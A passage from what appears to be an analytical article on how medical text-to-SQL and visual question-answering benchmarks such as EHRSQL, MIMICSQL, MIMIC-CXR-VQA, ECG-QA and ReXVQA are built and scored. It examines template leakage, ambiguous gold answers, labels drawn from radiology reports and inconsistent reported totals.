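The estimate is rough for datasets with few templates. Restaurants has 378 questions but only 23 different queries, so a network that learns SQL from scratch has about twenty examples of how to build a query. Some of its drop from 100% to 4% probably reflects this lack of variety. Current language models have already been trained on SQL before fine-tuning, so they should lose less.

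The result also depends on what counts as the same template. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of ATIS and GeoQuery that use another formal language instead of SQL, and the stricter split had little effect. In that language, "what state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have different formal versions, although they share one SQL query. A split by formal version can therefore put one question in the training set and its near-duplicate in the test set. A paper that reports a template split should define what counts as a different template.

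### EHRSQL: the same templates in every set

*EHRSQL*, the best-known hospital benchmark of this kind, uses the more lenient split. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) asked doctors, nurses, insurance reviewers and other staff at a South Korean university hospital what they often look up in patient records, and had them word each request as if they were asking a voice assistant. The 222 valid respondents supplied 1,742 questions without having seen the structure of any database.

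The researchers merged questions that differed only in wording and added simple variants, such as a question about prescriptions modelled on one about lab tests. This gave 174 answerable templates, plus 56 that the databases can't answer. Four graduate students spent five months writing SQL for MIMIC-III and for eICU, another public database of intensive-care patients. The questions range from a patient's date of birth to the five diagnoses with the lowest four-year survival. Of the queries, 93% involve a time. A program generates the questions by combining a question template with a time expression such as "since last year" and filling in the names.

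Every question template occurs in the training, validation and test sets, and only the paraphrases differ. The builders also kept most names as the database stores them, so a system rarely has to match "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction". They gave more test questions to templates a physician had rated important, which makes the mix less arbitrary than in most template benchmarks.

After fine-tuning, T5, a language model from 2019, correctly answered 95.4% of the answerable MIMIC-III test questions when it never declined to answer. It received only the question, so it must have learned the names of the tables and columns from the training queries. A second version that also received those names scored 95.3%. Learning the names from training is acceptable in a system for one hospital, but they would not carry over to another. The drug name is in a column called `drug` in MIMIC-III and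 `drugname` in eICU, so a query that T5 had learned for one database would fail on the other.

A high score on this split is evidence that a system recognises new wordings of known question types and fills in the names and times correctly for a database it has trained on. It is not evidence that the system can handle new question types. Some test questions require slightly more, because they combine a known question template with a time expression that never accompanied it in training. Lee and colleagues give examples of T5 handling such combinations but don't report a separate score for them.

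### Is answering known questions the real task?

The case for EHRSQL's split rests on the poll. If staff keep asking the same questions, a system that recognises those questions in any wording meets most of their needs, and a test on newly invented templates would measure an ability few people need. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues accept this reasoning when a dataset covers everything users might want to know. They recommend reporting results on both splits, since each tests something useful.

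The 174 templates may not cover what hospital staff ask. The poll asked for frequent questions, so it probably missed many rare ones, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single Korean hospital may not represent others. One could test coverage directly by collecting new questions from staff, preferably at other hospitals, and counting how many fit the templates. In the similar check on emrQA, only about half of the new questions fit.

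The accuracy users experience depends a good deal on how many of their questions fit known templates. Suppose 80% of staff questions fit, and a system answers 95% of these correctly but only 40% of the others. Its overall accuracy is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, and it is wrong most often on the unusual questions, where staff have the least idea what the answer should be.

EHRSQL's original split does not test the need that motivated the benchmark. Lee and colleagues explain that most hospital staff already search records through systems with predefined rules, and run into a bottleneck when they need something those rules don't cover. A hospital that needed only 174 kinds of question could offer a menu of 174 forms. Text-to-SQL would be more convenient than that menu, but its main promise is to answer questions that nobody prepared for.

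### Later versions and results

EHRSQL's builders changed the split two years later for a competition described in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024). The training set had 100 templates and the test set had 134, 34 of which were not in training. The 1,167 test questions, 233 of them unanswerable, were about a small public sample of a newer database, MIMIC-IV. The official ranking penalised wrong answers more heavily than refusals, but the organisers also reported plain accuracy, which counts correct refusals as right. The winning team, from LG AI Research and KAIST, reached 88.2% accuracy with a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT.

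The organisers did not report separate scores for known and new templates, so it is unknown how new templates affected accuracy. If the 934 answerable questions were spread evenly over the templates, about 237 of them used new ones. The winning system failed on 138 questions. Even if all of those used new templates, it answered about 99 of the 237 correctly, or 42%. Under the even-spread assumption, its true score on new templates could be anywhere from about 42% to 100%.

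The 34 templates were also not entirely secret, because they came from the original EHRSQL, which was already public. The KU-DMIS team used the original templates to generate extra training questions, which reintroduced some of the leakage that the new split was meant to remove. *KU-DMIS at EHRSQL 2024* (2024) describes the team's system, which also converts questions into templates before writing SQL. The system came fourth, with a plain accuracy of 72.1%, so access to the templates did not guarantee success.

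The closest thing to a more recent test of new templates is *CBR-to-SQL* (Nguyen, Moen and Marttinen, 2026). Its system gives GPT-4o examples instead of fine-tuning a model. It replaces the names in a question with labels for their places in the database, then retrieves the five most similar training questions to use as examples. GPT-4o drafts a query, and a second step corrects the names. For comparison, the researchers tested plain retrieval, which looks up whole questions in one step.

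They ran both systems with all the training examples and with roughly one example per query pattern, less than a tenth of the data. They then hid the closest of the five retrieved examples and some of the others, chosen at random.

| Benchmark and system | All examples | One per pattern | One per pattern, closest hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRSQL 2024, CBR-to-SQL | 89.5% | 83.7% | 75.1% |
| EHRSQL 2024, plain retrieval | 81.8% | 71.8% | 54.7% |
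| MIMICSQL, CBR-to-SQL | 89.4% | 87.1% | 80.6% |
| MIMICSQL, plain retrieval | 86.0% | 78.1% | 69.9% |

The middle column resembles the emrQA finding that a small share of the questions is enough for training. Because the researchers kept an example of nearly every pattern, it shows that repetition adds little, not that the systems can handle new patterns. The last column comes closer to testing that, because when each pattern has only one example, hiding the closest match often removes the pattern itself. Plain retrieval on EHRSQL then loses 17 points. This is still a milder test than a template split, since the reduced set has 492 examples for 100 templates and other examples of the same template usually remain, perhaps with a different time expression. GPT-4o is also well behind today's best models, which would probably lose less.

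Researchers still use templates to build new hospital datasets. *Generating Querying Code from Text for Multi-Modal Electronic Health Record* (2025) introduces a dataset with about 100 templates for tables, partly modelled on EHRSQL's question types, and about 80 for text.

### MIMICSQL under a harder split

A program generated the 10,000 questions in MIMICSQL, a 2020 benchmark, from five tables in MIMIC-III, and freelancers with medical knowledge reworded them. A random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, such as one question that counts the patients who speak one language and another that counts those who speak a different one. Deng, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, warn that models can do well on single-database datasets, which include MIMICSQL, by memorising query patterns.

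Tarbell, Choo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Generalization of Medical Text-to-SQL Models and Datasets*, tested this with a new split. An SQL query names one main table and can join others to it. In the new split, for example, training queries joined the table of lab tests to another table but never used it as the main one, while test queries did the reverse. A model that understood the database should handle both. They fine-tuned T5 on each split. For the new one, they also tried adding Spider, a large set of questions about non-medical databases, to the training data.

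| Execution accuracy of T5 | Random split | New split | New split, Spider added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template wording | 92.3% | 27.8% | 83.9% |
| Human rewording | 93.6% | 50.3% | 48.9% |

The new split removes a way of using a table rather than whole templates, yet T5 lost more than 40 points with either wording. In many of its errors, it joined tables in the ways it had seen in training. Adding Spider to the training data recovered most of the loss for the template wording, perhaps because Spider has similar phrasing, but none for the human rewording. Varied training data may therefore help with new query structures, but this experiment doesn't show that it reliably does.

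Recent work still uses the random split. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records*, report 95.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 23.1% before fine-tuning on the benchmark and 90.7% after, while MiniMax-M3, a large general-purpose model, reached 75.4% with a few examples in its prompt. Some of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning how this database stores things, such as its abbreviations for diagnoses, which a hospital would want a system to learn. The rest may come from familiar templates, and testing on a random split can't separate the two.

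### When the database allows several answers

Human-written questions avoid the repetition of templates, but their answer key can still be flawed. SimpleQuestions contains 108,442 questions about Freebase, a large public database of general facts. Annotators wrote each question from a single fact, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. A system must identify the subject and the relation. Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, showed that this is often impossible from the question alone.

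One of the questions is "who wrote gulliver's travels?". Freebase has four entries with that title: the book, a television miniseries, an American film and a French film. "Who wrote" can also refer to several relations, including a book's author, a film's writer and the person credited with a film's story. The gold answer is the story credit of the miniseries. A system that chooses the book's author, as most people would, is marked wrong, even if both entries lead to the same name. The gold answer to another question, "Name a character from gullivers travels", uses the book. Each annotator saw a single fact and not the other entries with the same title, so they had no reason to notice the problem.

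Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer estimated the resulting label ceiling in steps:

1. For each question, they found every Freebase entry that shares the subject's name.
2. They listed every relation that the same question pattern expresses anywhere in the dataset.
3. They kept the combinations that exist in Freebase and called a question ambiguous if more than one remained. This was the case for 33.9% of the 10,845 questions they examined.
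4. They assumed that a system would choose among the possible readings according to how common each is, which gives a ceiling of 85.2%.
5. They subtracted 1.8 points for questions that do not mention their subject at all, such as "Which book is written about?", which leaves 83.4%.

Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer's own model, a combination of standard methods, scored 78.1%. When they accepted any valid reading, the same answers scored 91.5%, so more than half of the apparent errors were reasonable interpretations. The true ceiling is probably a little below the estimated 83.4%, because the estimate misses ambiguities that involve slightly different wordings. Of 50 remaining errors they checked by hand, 14 involved such ambiguities. Another group had reported 86.8%, above the estimated ceiling, but neither Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer nor a second team could reproduce it.

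Hospital databases have the same problem. One MIMICSQL question is how many patients had "icd9 code 5771", a code from a standard medical classification. The database omits the decimal points from these codes, and the question doesn't indicate whether 5771 means 577.1, the diagnosis of chronic pancreatitis, or 57.71, an operation to remove the bladder. Qiu and colleagues found that their system counted patients with the diagnosis while the gold query counts those who had the operation, so the answer was marked wrong.

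Template builders can prevent some of this because they can fix a whole family of questions at once. Lee and colleagues removed templates such as "When did this patient get {slot} today?", which doesn't specify whether the slot holds a drug or a lab test. For the 2024 competition, the organisers also deleted values that occurred in more than one table. This raises the label ceiling but makes the test easier than querying a real hospital database, which still contains the duplicates.

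Errors in the gold queries are harder to notice. While standardising older datasets, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues corrected queries that left out a condition, such as the year in a question about papers from 2015, or that turned "more than 5" into "more than 4". As with wrong labels, a model that has learned such an error from the training set is marked correct, while one that writes the correct query can be marked wrong.

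## MIMIC-CXR-VQA and ECG-QA: answers taken from reports

With medical images, unlike hospital databases, the record that supplies the answers is separate from the evidence the system sees. Bae and colleagues built MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a set of chest X-ray questions, as a component of EHRXQA. A system receives an X-ray and a question, but for 89% of the test questions the gold answer comes from what a radiologist wrote about that X-ray. The other questions are about the direction of the X-ray beam, the patient's sex, and the width of the heart or the space around it. Their answers come from the image's metadata and from measurements.

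### From the X-ray to the gold answer

An answer about a finding passes through four steps:

1. A radiologist in a Boston hospital looked at the X-ray and wrote a report as part of the patient's ordinary care.
2. Software turned the report into a graph that links findings to body regions. Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021), in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, describe how it did this for 217,013 reports. It kept only the sentences that give findings and conclusions, searched them for 271 terms, and decided whether each mention affirmed or denied the finding. It then linked the finding to a region named in the same sentence.
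3. Bae and colleagues chose one frontal image from each examination and converted its graph into 563 entries, each marked present or absent. The entries cover 36 body regions and 68 findings, devices and other attributes.
4. A program filled a template and computed the answer from these entries.

MIMIC-CXR-VQA has 48 templates, with an average of 16.5 paraphrases each. Some cover a single entry, while others combine several, such as "Are there signs of abnormalities in both the left lung and the right lung?" Together they produced 377,391 combinations of an image, a question and an answer.

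| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 133,687 | 8,610 | 500 |
| Questions with answers | 290,031 | 73,567 | 13,793 |
| Source of the labels | Software | Software | Software, corrected by clinicians |

The test set has 13,793 questions, but each image has about 28 of them, so scores are less precise than they would be if every question were independent. A score of 69% would have a standard error of 0.4 points with independent questions, and 2.1 points if a system got either all or none of each image's questions right. The true value lies somewhere between, so a difference of one point between two systems may be due to chance.

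### Errors between the image and the label

Radiologists don't report everything they can see on an X-ray. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists write mainly to address the doctor's reason for ordering it. One patient in their data had low blood pressure, and the doctor wanted to check for pneumonia. A radiologist looking for pneumonia might not mention an old rib fracture or a slightly curved spine, but the benchmark has questions about both.

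None of the 563 entries can be marked "not mentioned". No radiologist makes 563 statements about one X-ray, so most of the entries marked "absent" must be findings the report didn't mention. Treating an unmentioned finding as absent is usually safe for a large pneumothorax, because a radiologist who saw one would report it. It is least safe for old, minor or incidental findings.

Newer benchmarks still count unmentioned findings as absent. *ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to structure reports, including 1,417 from the same X-ray collection, and then generated questions from templates. Findings that a radiologist did not mention became questions with a negative answer. A second language model tried to answer every question from the radiologist's report, and the researchers dropped the questions it tended to get wrong. This removes many extraction errors, but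 it can't reveal findings the radiologist omitted, because the model never receives the image. Counting unmentioned findings as absent is easier to defend here because Shi and colleagues use the questions to compare computer-written reports with a radiologist's. However, a program still loses marks for describing a real finding that the radiologist left out.

According to Wu and colleagues, radiologists also draw on CT scans, laboratory results and the patient's history. The same white patch could be pneumonia, bleeding or fluid, and the radiologist might choose among them based on whether the patient has a fever. The system under test receives no history and only one frontal image, while the radiologist often had a side view as well. If a little fluid around the lung was visible only in the side view, the gold answer is "yes" for an image that doesn't show it.

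The software also introduces errors. It links a finding to a region only within a single sentence, but radiologists sometimes spread a description over two. It labels findings only as affirmed or denied, so it has no obvious label for "possible pneumonia". Bae and colleagues then extend each positive label to broader categories, which can multiply a mistake. For example, the software might wrongly place a consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, in the lower left lung. The extension step would then also mark a consolidation in the left lung as a whole and an opacity in both places, so one mistake would produce four wrong entries.

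| Source of error | Example | Would checking labels against the report catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the image | The radiologist misses a small nodule | No |
| Writing the report | The radiologist leaves out an old fracture | No |
| Outside knowledge | The radiologist names pneumonia because of a fever | No |
| Choice of image | The fluid is visible only from the side | No |
| Extraction | The software assigns an opacity to the wrong lung | Yes |

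### What the 0.984 agreement measures

Clinicians checked the labels of the 500 test images against the reports. *Chest ImaGenome Dataset* (Wu, Agu and colleagues, 2021), the documentation published with the data, describes a spreadsheet in which each row held one sentence from a report and one link that the software had extracted from it. The annotators decided whether each link was correct and marked anything the software had missed. They used the X-rays only for a separate task, correcting the outlines of body regions.

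Bae and colleagues cite an agreement between annotators of 0.984 on 500 reports as a reason to trust the uncorrected labels, which they used for training. The figure shows that people who read the same sentences nearly always judged them the same way, but not how often a label is right about the X-ray. Nor does it directly measure the software's accuracy, because two annotators who reject the same wrong label also agree. A better measure for the training labels would be how many of the software's links the annotators kept and how many findings they had to add.

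When answers come from reports, a system learns to predict what radiologists mention, which can differ from what the image shows. Suppose 100 X-rays show a curved spine, and radiologists mention it in the 60 most pronounced cases. If asked whether each X-ray shows a curved spine, a system that detects all 100 is marked wrong on 40, while one that answers "yes" only when the curve is pronounced enough for a radiologist to mention is marked right on all of them. Training favors the second system, which may be useful for drafting reports but is worse at finding curved spines.

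Several radiologists would have to answer the test questions from the X-rays alone to measure how well the dataset's answers match the images. Bae and colleagues report no such test. They trained a separate model to estimate how well a system could do.

### Scores on MIMIC-CXR-VQA

The benchmark has 110 possible answers: 36 regions, 68 attributes, two sexes, two views, "yes" and "no". Some questions require more than one. Always answering "yes" scores 25.4%, and giving each template's most common answer scores 32.4%. Bae and colleagues compared these baselines with three neural networks that process images and text together. They first trained all three on the same collection of X-rays and reports, then fine-tuned them on the benchmark.

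| Accuracy by subject of question | Test questions | Majority per template | PubMedCLIP | MedViLL | M3AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the view | 386 | 48.7% | 87.5% | 90.2% | 98.6% |
| Patient's sex | 396 | 50.0% | 51.3% | 67.2% | 90.9% |
| Size of the heart or nearby structures | 705 | 43.3% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Whether a finding is present | 4,566 | 50.4% | 70.1% | 76.0% | 79.5% |
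| Abnormalities in general | 3,199 | 29.0% | 50.3% | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Which finding | 2,578 | 12.4% | 45.2% | 53.1% | 60.2% |
| Which body region | 1,963 | 11.7% | 38.5% | 45.3% | 51.9% |
| All questions | 13,793 | 32.4% | 56.5% | 63.6% | 69.2% |

M3AE scores 37 points above the majority baseline, so it learned more than each template's most common answer. But the overall baseline is low, at 32.4%, mainly because a fixed answer rarely matches when the correct answer is a list. Half the test questions are yes/no. On those about whether a finding is present, a fixed answer is right about half the time, and M3AE's lead is 29 points.

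Bae and colleagues take the 32.4% as evidence that the questions reveal little about their answers. This is partly justified, because they chose questions and images so that the answers to each question would vary. But they did not train a model on the questions without the images, and M3AE's lead over such a model could be smaller than 37 points. Other researchers have checked more directly whether models use the image, by pairing questions from the same collection with different X-rays.

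The software's extraction errors are probably not the main limit on M3AE's score. M3AE scored 70.2% on the validation set, where the labels are uncorrected, and 69.2% on the corrected test set. The majority baseline fell by about two points between the two sets, so M3AE's lead was about the same in both. If M3AE had depended heavily on imitating the software's mistakes, its lead should have shrunk. However, the two sets contain different patients, and the comparison does not measure the effect of omissions, which are equally present in both sets.

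### A reference score for perception

Even experienced radiologists misread chest X-rays, so an accuracy of 69% could reflect a weak system or findings that are hard to see. To distinguish these explanations, Bae and colleagues trained a reference classifier that doesn't have to interpret a question. It is given the outlines of the body regions and has a separate output for each finding. For training, they broke the benchmark's complex questions into simple ones of the form "Is there {attribute} in the {object}?"

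The comparison covers 82 pairs of a finding and a region. It uses AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case with the finding than to a random case without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A question-answering model's relative score is its AUROC divided by the reference classifier's.

| Finding and region | Reference classifier | M3AE | PubMedCLIP |
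|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker and wires, heart | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.551 |
| Pneumonia, right lung | 0.867 | 0.816 | 0.668 |
| Lung lesion, left lung | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.577 |
| Breathing tube, where the windpipe divides | 0.671 | 0.916 | 0.754 |

PubMedCLIP's score of 0.551 for pacemakers is a failure of the model, because the reference classifier ranks every case correctly from the same images. M3AE's score of 0.685 for lung lesions is also low, but the reference classifier does no better, so the lesions may be hard to see or the labels may be unreliable. Better handling of the questions would probably not raise the lung lesion score much.

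A model can outperform the reference classifier, though. M3AE does so on most of the 82 pairs, and its relative score averages 1.05. The breathing tube is an extreme case. The reference classifier concentrates on the small area where the windpipe divides, but a correctly placed tube ends above that area, and M3AE can use the whole image. A relative score of 1 therefore means only that a model has performed as well as one particular classifier.

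That classifier also learned from labels taken from reports. It will score low on a finding that radiologists see easily but mention inconsistently, just as it will on one that is hard to see. The reference therefore estimates how well a model can predict the labels from the image, which differs somewhat from how easy the finding is to see.

### How much training data helps

Because emrQA was so repetitive, Bae and colleagues tested whether MIMIC-CXR-VQA was too. They fine-tuned each model once on increasing shares of the templates and the questions made from them.

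| Share of templates | PubMedCLIP | MedViLL | M3AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.1% | 44.8% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 48.4% | 54.4% | 61.3% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| 100% | 56.5% | 63.6% | 69.2% |

They concluded that the questions are not redundant. That seems right up to about half the data, and it contrasts clearly with emrQA, where a twentieth of the Relation questions was enough. But adding the second half raised M3AE's score by only 0.3 points, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

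The scores at 5% may also be low because some kinds of question were missing from training. The percentages seem to refer to the 794 paraphrased wordings, since 5% of the 48 templates would be only two or three. Five per cent of 794 is about 40 wordings, too few to cover all 48 templates. The experiment changed the number of questions and the variety of templates together, so it can't show which of them helped. Keeping all the templates and reducing only the number of X-rays would show whether the models need more images.

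### EHRXQA: when a question needs many images

EHRXQA combines X-ray questions with questions about a hospital database. Of its 46,152 questions, 13,257 need both sources. One template produces questions about whether a patient who received a certain drug later had an X-ray with an abnormal heart outline during the same hospital stay. In Bae and colleagues' system, ChatGPT writes a database query that can call M3AE as a function. The query finds the relevant X-rays, M3AE answers a simple question about each, and the database combines the results.

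This design let the researchers separate mistakes in the query from mistakes in reading the X-ray by running the system with both ChatGPT's queries and the correct ones.

| X-rays the question needs | Accuracy with the correct query | Accuracy with ChatGPT's query |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Two from the same patient | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Several from the same patient | 39.6% | 39.6% |
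| Those of a group of patients | 5.0% | 1.7% |

Supplying the correct query hardly improves accuracy, so nearly all the errors come from reading the X-rays. But ChatGPT had an easy task, because its prompt included the ten training questions most similar to the test question, along with their queries, and the training and test questions use the same templates. With ten fixed examples instead, accuracy on the database-only questions fell from 92.9% to 30.0%.

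Accuracy collapses on groups of patients mostly because errors on single X-rays compound. If M3AE answers correctly for 80% of X-rays and its errors are independent, it gets all of ten X-rays right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Two errors can cancel in a count, but any error makes a list of patients wrong. Errors in the gold answers compound in the same way, so label errors that hardly matter for single images can severely limit scores on questions about a whole ward. If 1% of the labels are wrong about the image, a perfect reader would match the gold list for 50 X-rays only about 61% of the time.

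### ECG-QA: questions about heart traces

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity, usually as twelve traces called leads. Oh and colleagues built ECG-QA from 16,054 ten-second recordings in PTB-XL, a public collection with cardiologists' reports and annotations. They used 70 templates to generate 414,348 questions of three types. Verify questions ask whether something is present, choose questions offer two options, and query questions ask for everything that applies. A question can be about one ECG, two successive ECGs from the same patient, or ECGs from two different patients.

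The mix of questions in ECG-QA is far from what a cardiologist would ask. Comparisons between different patients make up 43% of the test set. Oh and colleagues concede that these may seem unrealistic, but included them to test whether a system can compare two ECGs.

ECG-QA takes some of its answers from reports, as MIMIC-CXR-VQA does. To find out which lead showed an abnormality, the researchers machine-translated the mostly German reports into English and searched them for set patterns of words. Unlike the X-ray records, these records preserve some doubt. PTB-XL gives each diagnosis a likelihood based on the words in the report, and if it lies between 15% and 80%, the gold answer is "not sure". A system that correctly answers "not sure" has predicted that the cardiologist hedged, though another cardiologist might have been certain about the same trace.

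Other answers come from the ECG signal. Software measured the intervals between waves and the heart axis, the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity. The benchmark can therefore be used to roughly compare answers taken from reports with answers measured from the signal. The table gives accuracy on verify questions about a single ECG.

| Subject | Source of the answer | Majority | M3AE |
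|---|---|---|---|
| Heart axis | Measured from the signal | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| Intervals and durations | Measured from the signal | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Extra heartbeats | Annotations | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| Stage of a heart attack | Annotations | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Diagnoses and abnormal waves | Mainly codes and reports | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| Noise in the recording | Annotations | 67.1% | 68.0% |

M3AE, which Oh and colleagues adapted from images to ECGs, gains 22 points over the baseline on the heart axis but only seven on diagnoses. We would expect this gap if the trace always contains enough information for an answer measured from it, but not always for one taken from a report. The gap could also arise because diagnoses are harder to recognise. M3AE does almost as well on extra heartbeats as on the heart axis, even though the labels for extra heartbeats come from annotations.

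### What the ECG baselines show

Oh and colleagues did train a question-only model, and also a model that received only the ECG. The table gives exact-match scores.

| Question type | Majority | Question only | ECG only | M3AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ECG, verify | 67.7% | 67.7% | 67.3% | 74.6% |
| One ECG, choose | 31.2% | 31.0% | 31.4% | 57.1% |
| One ECG, query | 23.2% | 24.0% | 27.0% | 41.0% |
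| Same patient, verify | 62.8% | 65.7% | 59.5% | 75.5% |
| Same patient, query | 16.9% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 20.1% |
| Different patients, verify | 66.1% | 66.2% | 61.1% | 75.3% |

On query questions that compare different patients, M3AE scored only 4.2%, against 1.1% for the majority answer.

M3AE's 74.6% on verify questions is only seven points above the score of a question-only model, which never receives the ECG. Its 57.1% on choose questions is much lower but 26 points above the question-only score, so it is better evidence that M3AE used the trace.

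The question-only model never does much better than the majority answer, but its AUROC on single-ECG verify questions is 0.63, so it learned something from the wording about which questions are more likely to have the answer "yes". The sampling probably explains why this didn't raise its accuracy. Oh and colleagues aimed for two negative cases per positive one and allowed up to five for rare findings. "Yes" is therefore more common for some findings than for others, but "no" is generally still the best guess.

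They also estimated an upper bound, much as Bae and colleagues did. They trained three strong ECG classifiers on the single-ECG questions and took the best result for each finding. The average accuracy was 85.4%, against 80.8% for M3AE when every finding counts equally. The bound means very little for some findings. On "T-wave abnormality", an irregularity in one part of the heartbeat, all three classifiers scored 83.3%, with AUROCs close to 0.5. Always answering "no" would give the same accuracy, because there were five negative cases for each positive one.

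### Progress since 2023

Later fine-tuned systems scored higher on ECG-QA, but the gains were very uneven. *Q-HEART* (Pham, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines a one-billion-parameter language model with an ECG network already trained on a separate collection of about 800,000 recordings with reports. For each question, it also retrieves reports of similar ECGs from that collection. The researchers tested it on the questions about a single ECG.

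| Question type | Question only | M3AE (2023) | Q-HEART (2025) | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | 67.7% | 74.6% | 90.9% | +16.3 |
| Choose | 31.0% | 57.1% | 60.3% | +3.2 |
| Query | 24.0% | 41.0% | 32.9% | −8.1 |
| Mean of the three types | 40.9% | 57.6% | 61.4% | +3.8 |

Nearly all the progress is on verify questions, and Q-HEART does worse than M3AE on query questions. The mean weights the three question types equally, but query questions are the most numerous. If every question counts equally, Q-HEART scores 57.9% and M3AE 55.6%, and the gain shrinks from 3.8 points to 2.4.

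Pham and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak result on query questions. M3AE selects from a fixed set of labels, while Q-HEART has to write its answer. Q-HEART's language model is also small and has no special medical training, and its ECG network was not designed to measure intervals precisely. The strict scoring also lowers the result, since a system that names two of three findings gets no credit. A larger language model might therefore raise the score considerably, even if the system interpreted the ECG no more accurately.

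The 90.9% on verify questions is harder to interpret because it is above the 85.4% that Oh and colleagues gave as an upper bound. The findings are weighted differently in the two figures, but M3AE's score was lower when every question counted equally, so the weighting is unlikely to explain why it exceeded the bound. As with the X-ray reference classifier, the supposed bound was probably just the performance of the classifiers available at the time.

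Q-HEART's small improvement on choose questions is also odd, given how well it does on verify questions. A choose question amounts to two verify questions, one about each option. If Q-HEART recognises each finding correctly 91% of the time and its errors are independent, it should get about 83% of choose questions right (0.909²), but it scores 60.3%. The choose questions may involve harder cases, or the language model may fail to combine information about the two options. Q-HEART may also have learned patterns in the verify questions that don't help with choose questions. Pham and colleagues removed several parts of their system in turn to measure what each contributed, but they did not test it without the ECG, which would have shown how much of its 90.9% accuracy on verify questions depends on the trace.

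## ReXVQA: high scores without the X-ray

Templates are an obvious explanation for shortcuts, because a system can learn the usual answer to a question it has seen thousands of times. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier chest X-ray benchmarks, including MIMIC-CXR-VQA, for relying on rigid templates that fail to capture how radiologists reason. For *ReXVQA*, they instead had a language model write about 695,000 multiple-choice questions from radiologists' reports. If templates were the main cause of shortcuts, a system without the X-rays should do poorly on ReXVQA.

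### From a report to four options

The reports describe 160,000 chest X-ray examinations from four US health systems. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a bulleted list of normal and abnormal findings. Given a second prompt, it turned the list into questions, each with four options, a gold answer and an explanation. Radiologists commented on the results, and the researchers wrote twelve major versions of this prompt. Automatic checks removed badly formatted questions and near-duplicates.

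Pal and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the reports, to stop it from inventing findings in the images. The gold answers therefore depend on what the radiologist chose to mention, as in MIMIC-CXR-VQA.

This is a particular problem for negation questions, which are about absent findings and make up 36.5% of the benchmark. For example, P17's report mentions an opacity at the left base and rules out a pneumothorax. GPT-4o might generate a question about which finding is absent, with the options "pneumothorax", "left-sided opacity", "rib fracture" and "enlarged heart". The gold answer would be "pneumothorax", but P17 probably has no rib fracture or enlarged heart either, so three of the four options could be right.

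Radiologists who reviewed 120 early questions found that 13 of them (10.8%) had several valid answers, most often because of this problem. Another eight included needless comparisons, six needed changes to be clinically valid, and four contained findings that GPT-4o had made up. (Pal and colleagues give the sample as 220 questions in the later conference version of the paper, but the percentages only fit 120.) The researchers then checked questions against the reports, removed faulty ones and revised the prompts. They report two errors in a later set of 300 questions. If the reviewers were looking for the same faults, this is a real improvement, since the 95% confidence interval for the later error rate only goes up to about 2.4%.

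A review like this is unlikely to reveal a statistical shortcut, though. Suppose "pneumothorax" is nearly always the gold answer when a negation question offers it. A radiologist reading these questions one at a time would see nothing wrong, because the pattern only appears across thousands of them. Training a model on the questions without the images would expose such a pattern, but Pal and colleagues report no text-only baseline.

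### Scores of models and residents

The researchers tested eight models on 41,007 questions that they keep private for a public leaderboard. MedGemma, a medical model from Google with 4 billion parameters, did best. Guessing would score 25%.

| Question type | Private questions | MedGemma | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Eagle2 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: what is absent | 15,408 | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 79.5% |
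| Presence: what is there | 14,452 | 85.2% | 62.2% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Diagnosis: what would explain the findings | 8,585 | 76.7% | 62.2% | 68.2% | 62.2% |
| Location | 2,383 | 83.5% | 59.6% | 57.0% | 37.1% |
| Measurement | 179 | 80.5% | 46.9% | 57.0% | 22.2% |
| Published total | 41,007 | 83.2% | 63.3% | 64.4% | 47.5% |
| Total if every question counts equally | 41,007 | 83.2% | 70.8% | 69.2% | 58.0% |

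The published totals are not comparable. MedGemma's total counts every question equally, but the totals for the other seven models average their scores on the five question types, so the 179 measurement questions count as much as the 15,408 negation questions. Counting every question equally for all the models moves Gemini 1.5 Pro from fifth place to second and shrinks MedGemma's lead over the runner-up from 16.7 points to 12.4.

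The gap between negation and presence questions is also suspicious. Phi-3.5 gets 79.5% of the negation questions right but only 36.4% of the presence questions, although both require a system to recognise findings. Radiologists repeatedly rule out the same few conditions in their reports, so a model familiar with such reports could often guess which absent finding the question is about. Phi-3.5 may instead tend to treat findings as absent. Running it without the X-rays would help distinguish these explanations.

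Three radiology residents in their third or fourth year of specialist training also answered questions about 200 randomly sampled cases. They scored 77.27%, 69.70% and 65.66%, while MedGemma scored 83.84%. Pal and colleagues call this the first time that AI has consistently outperformed experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

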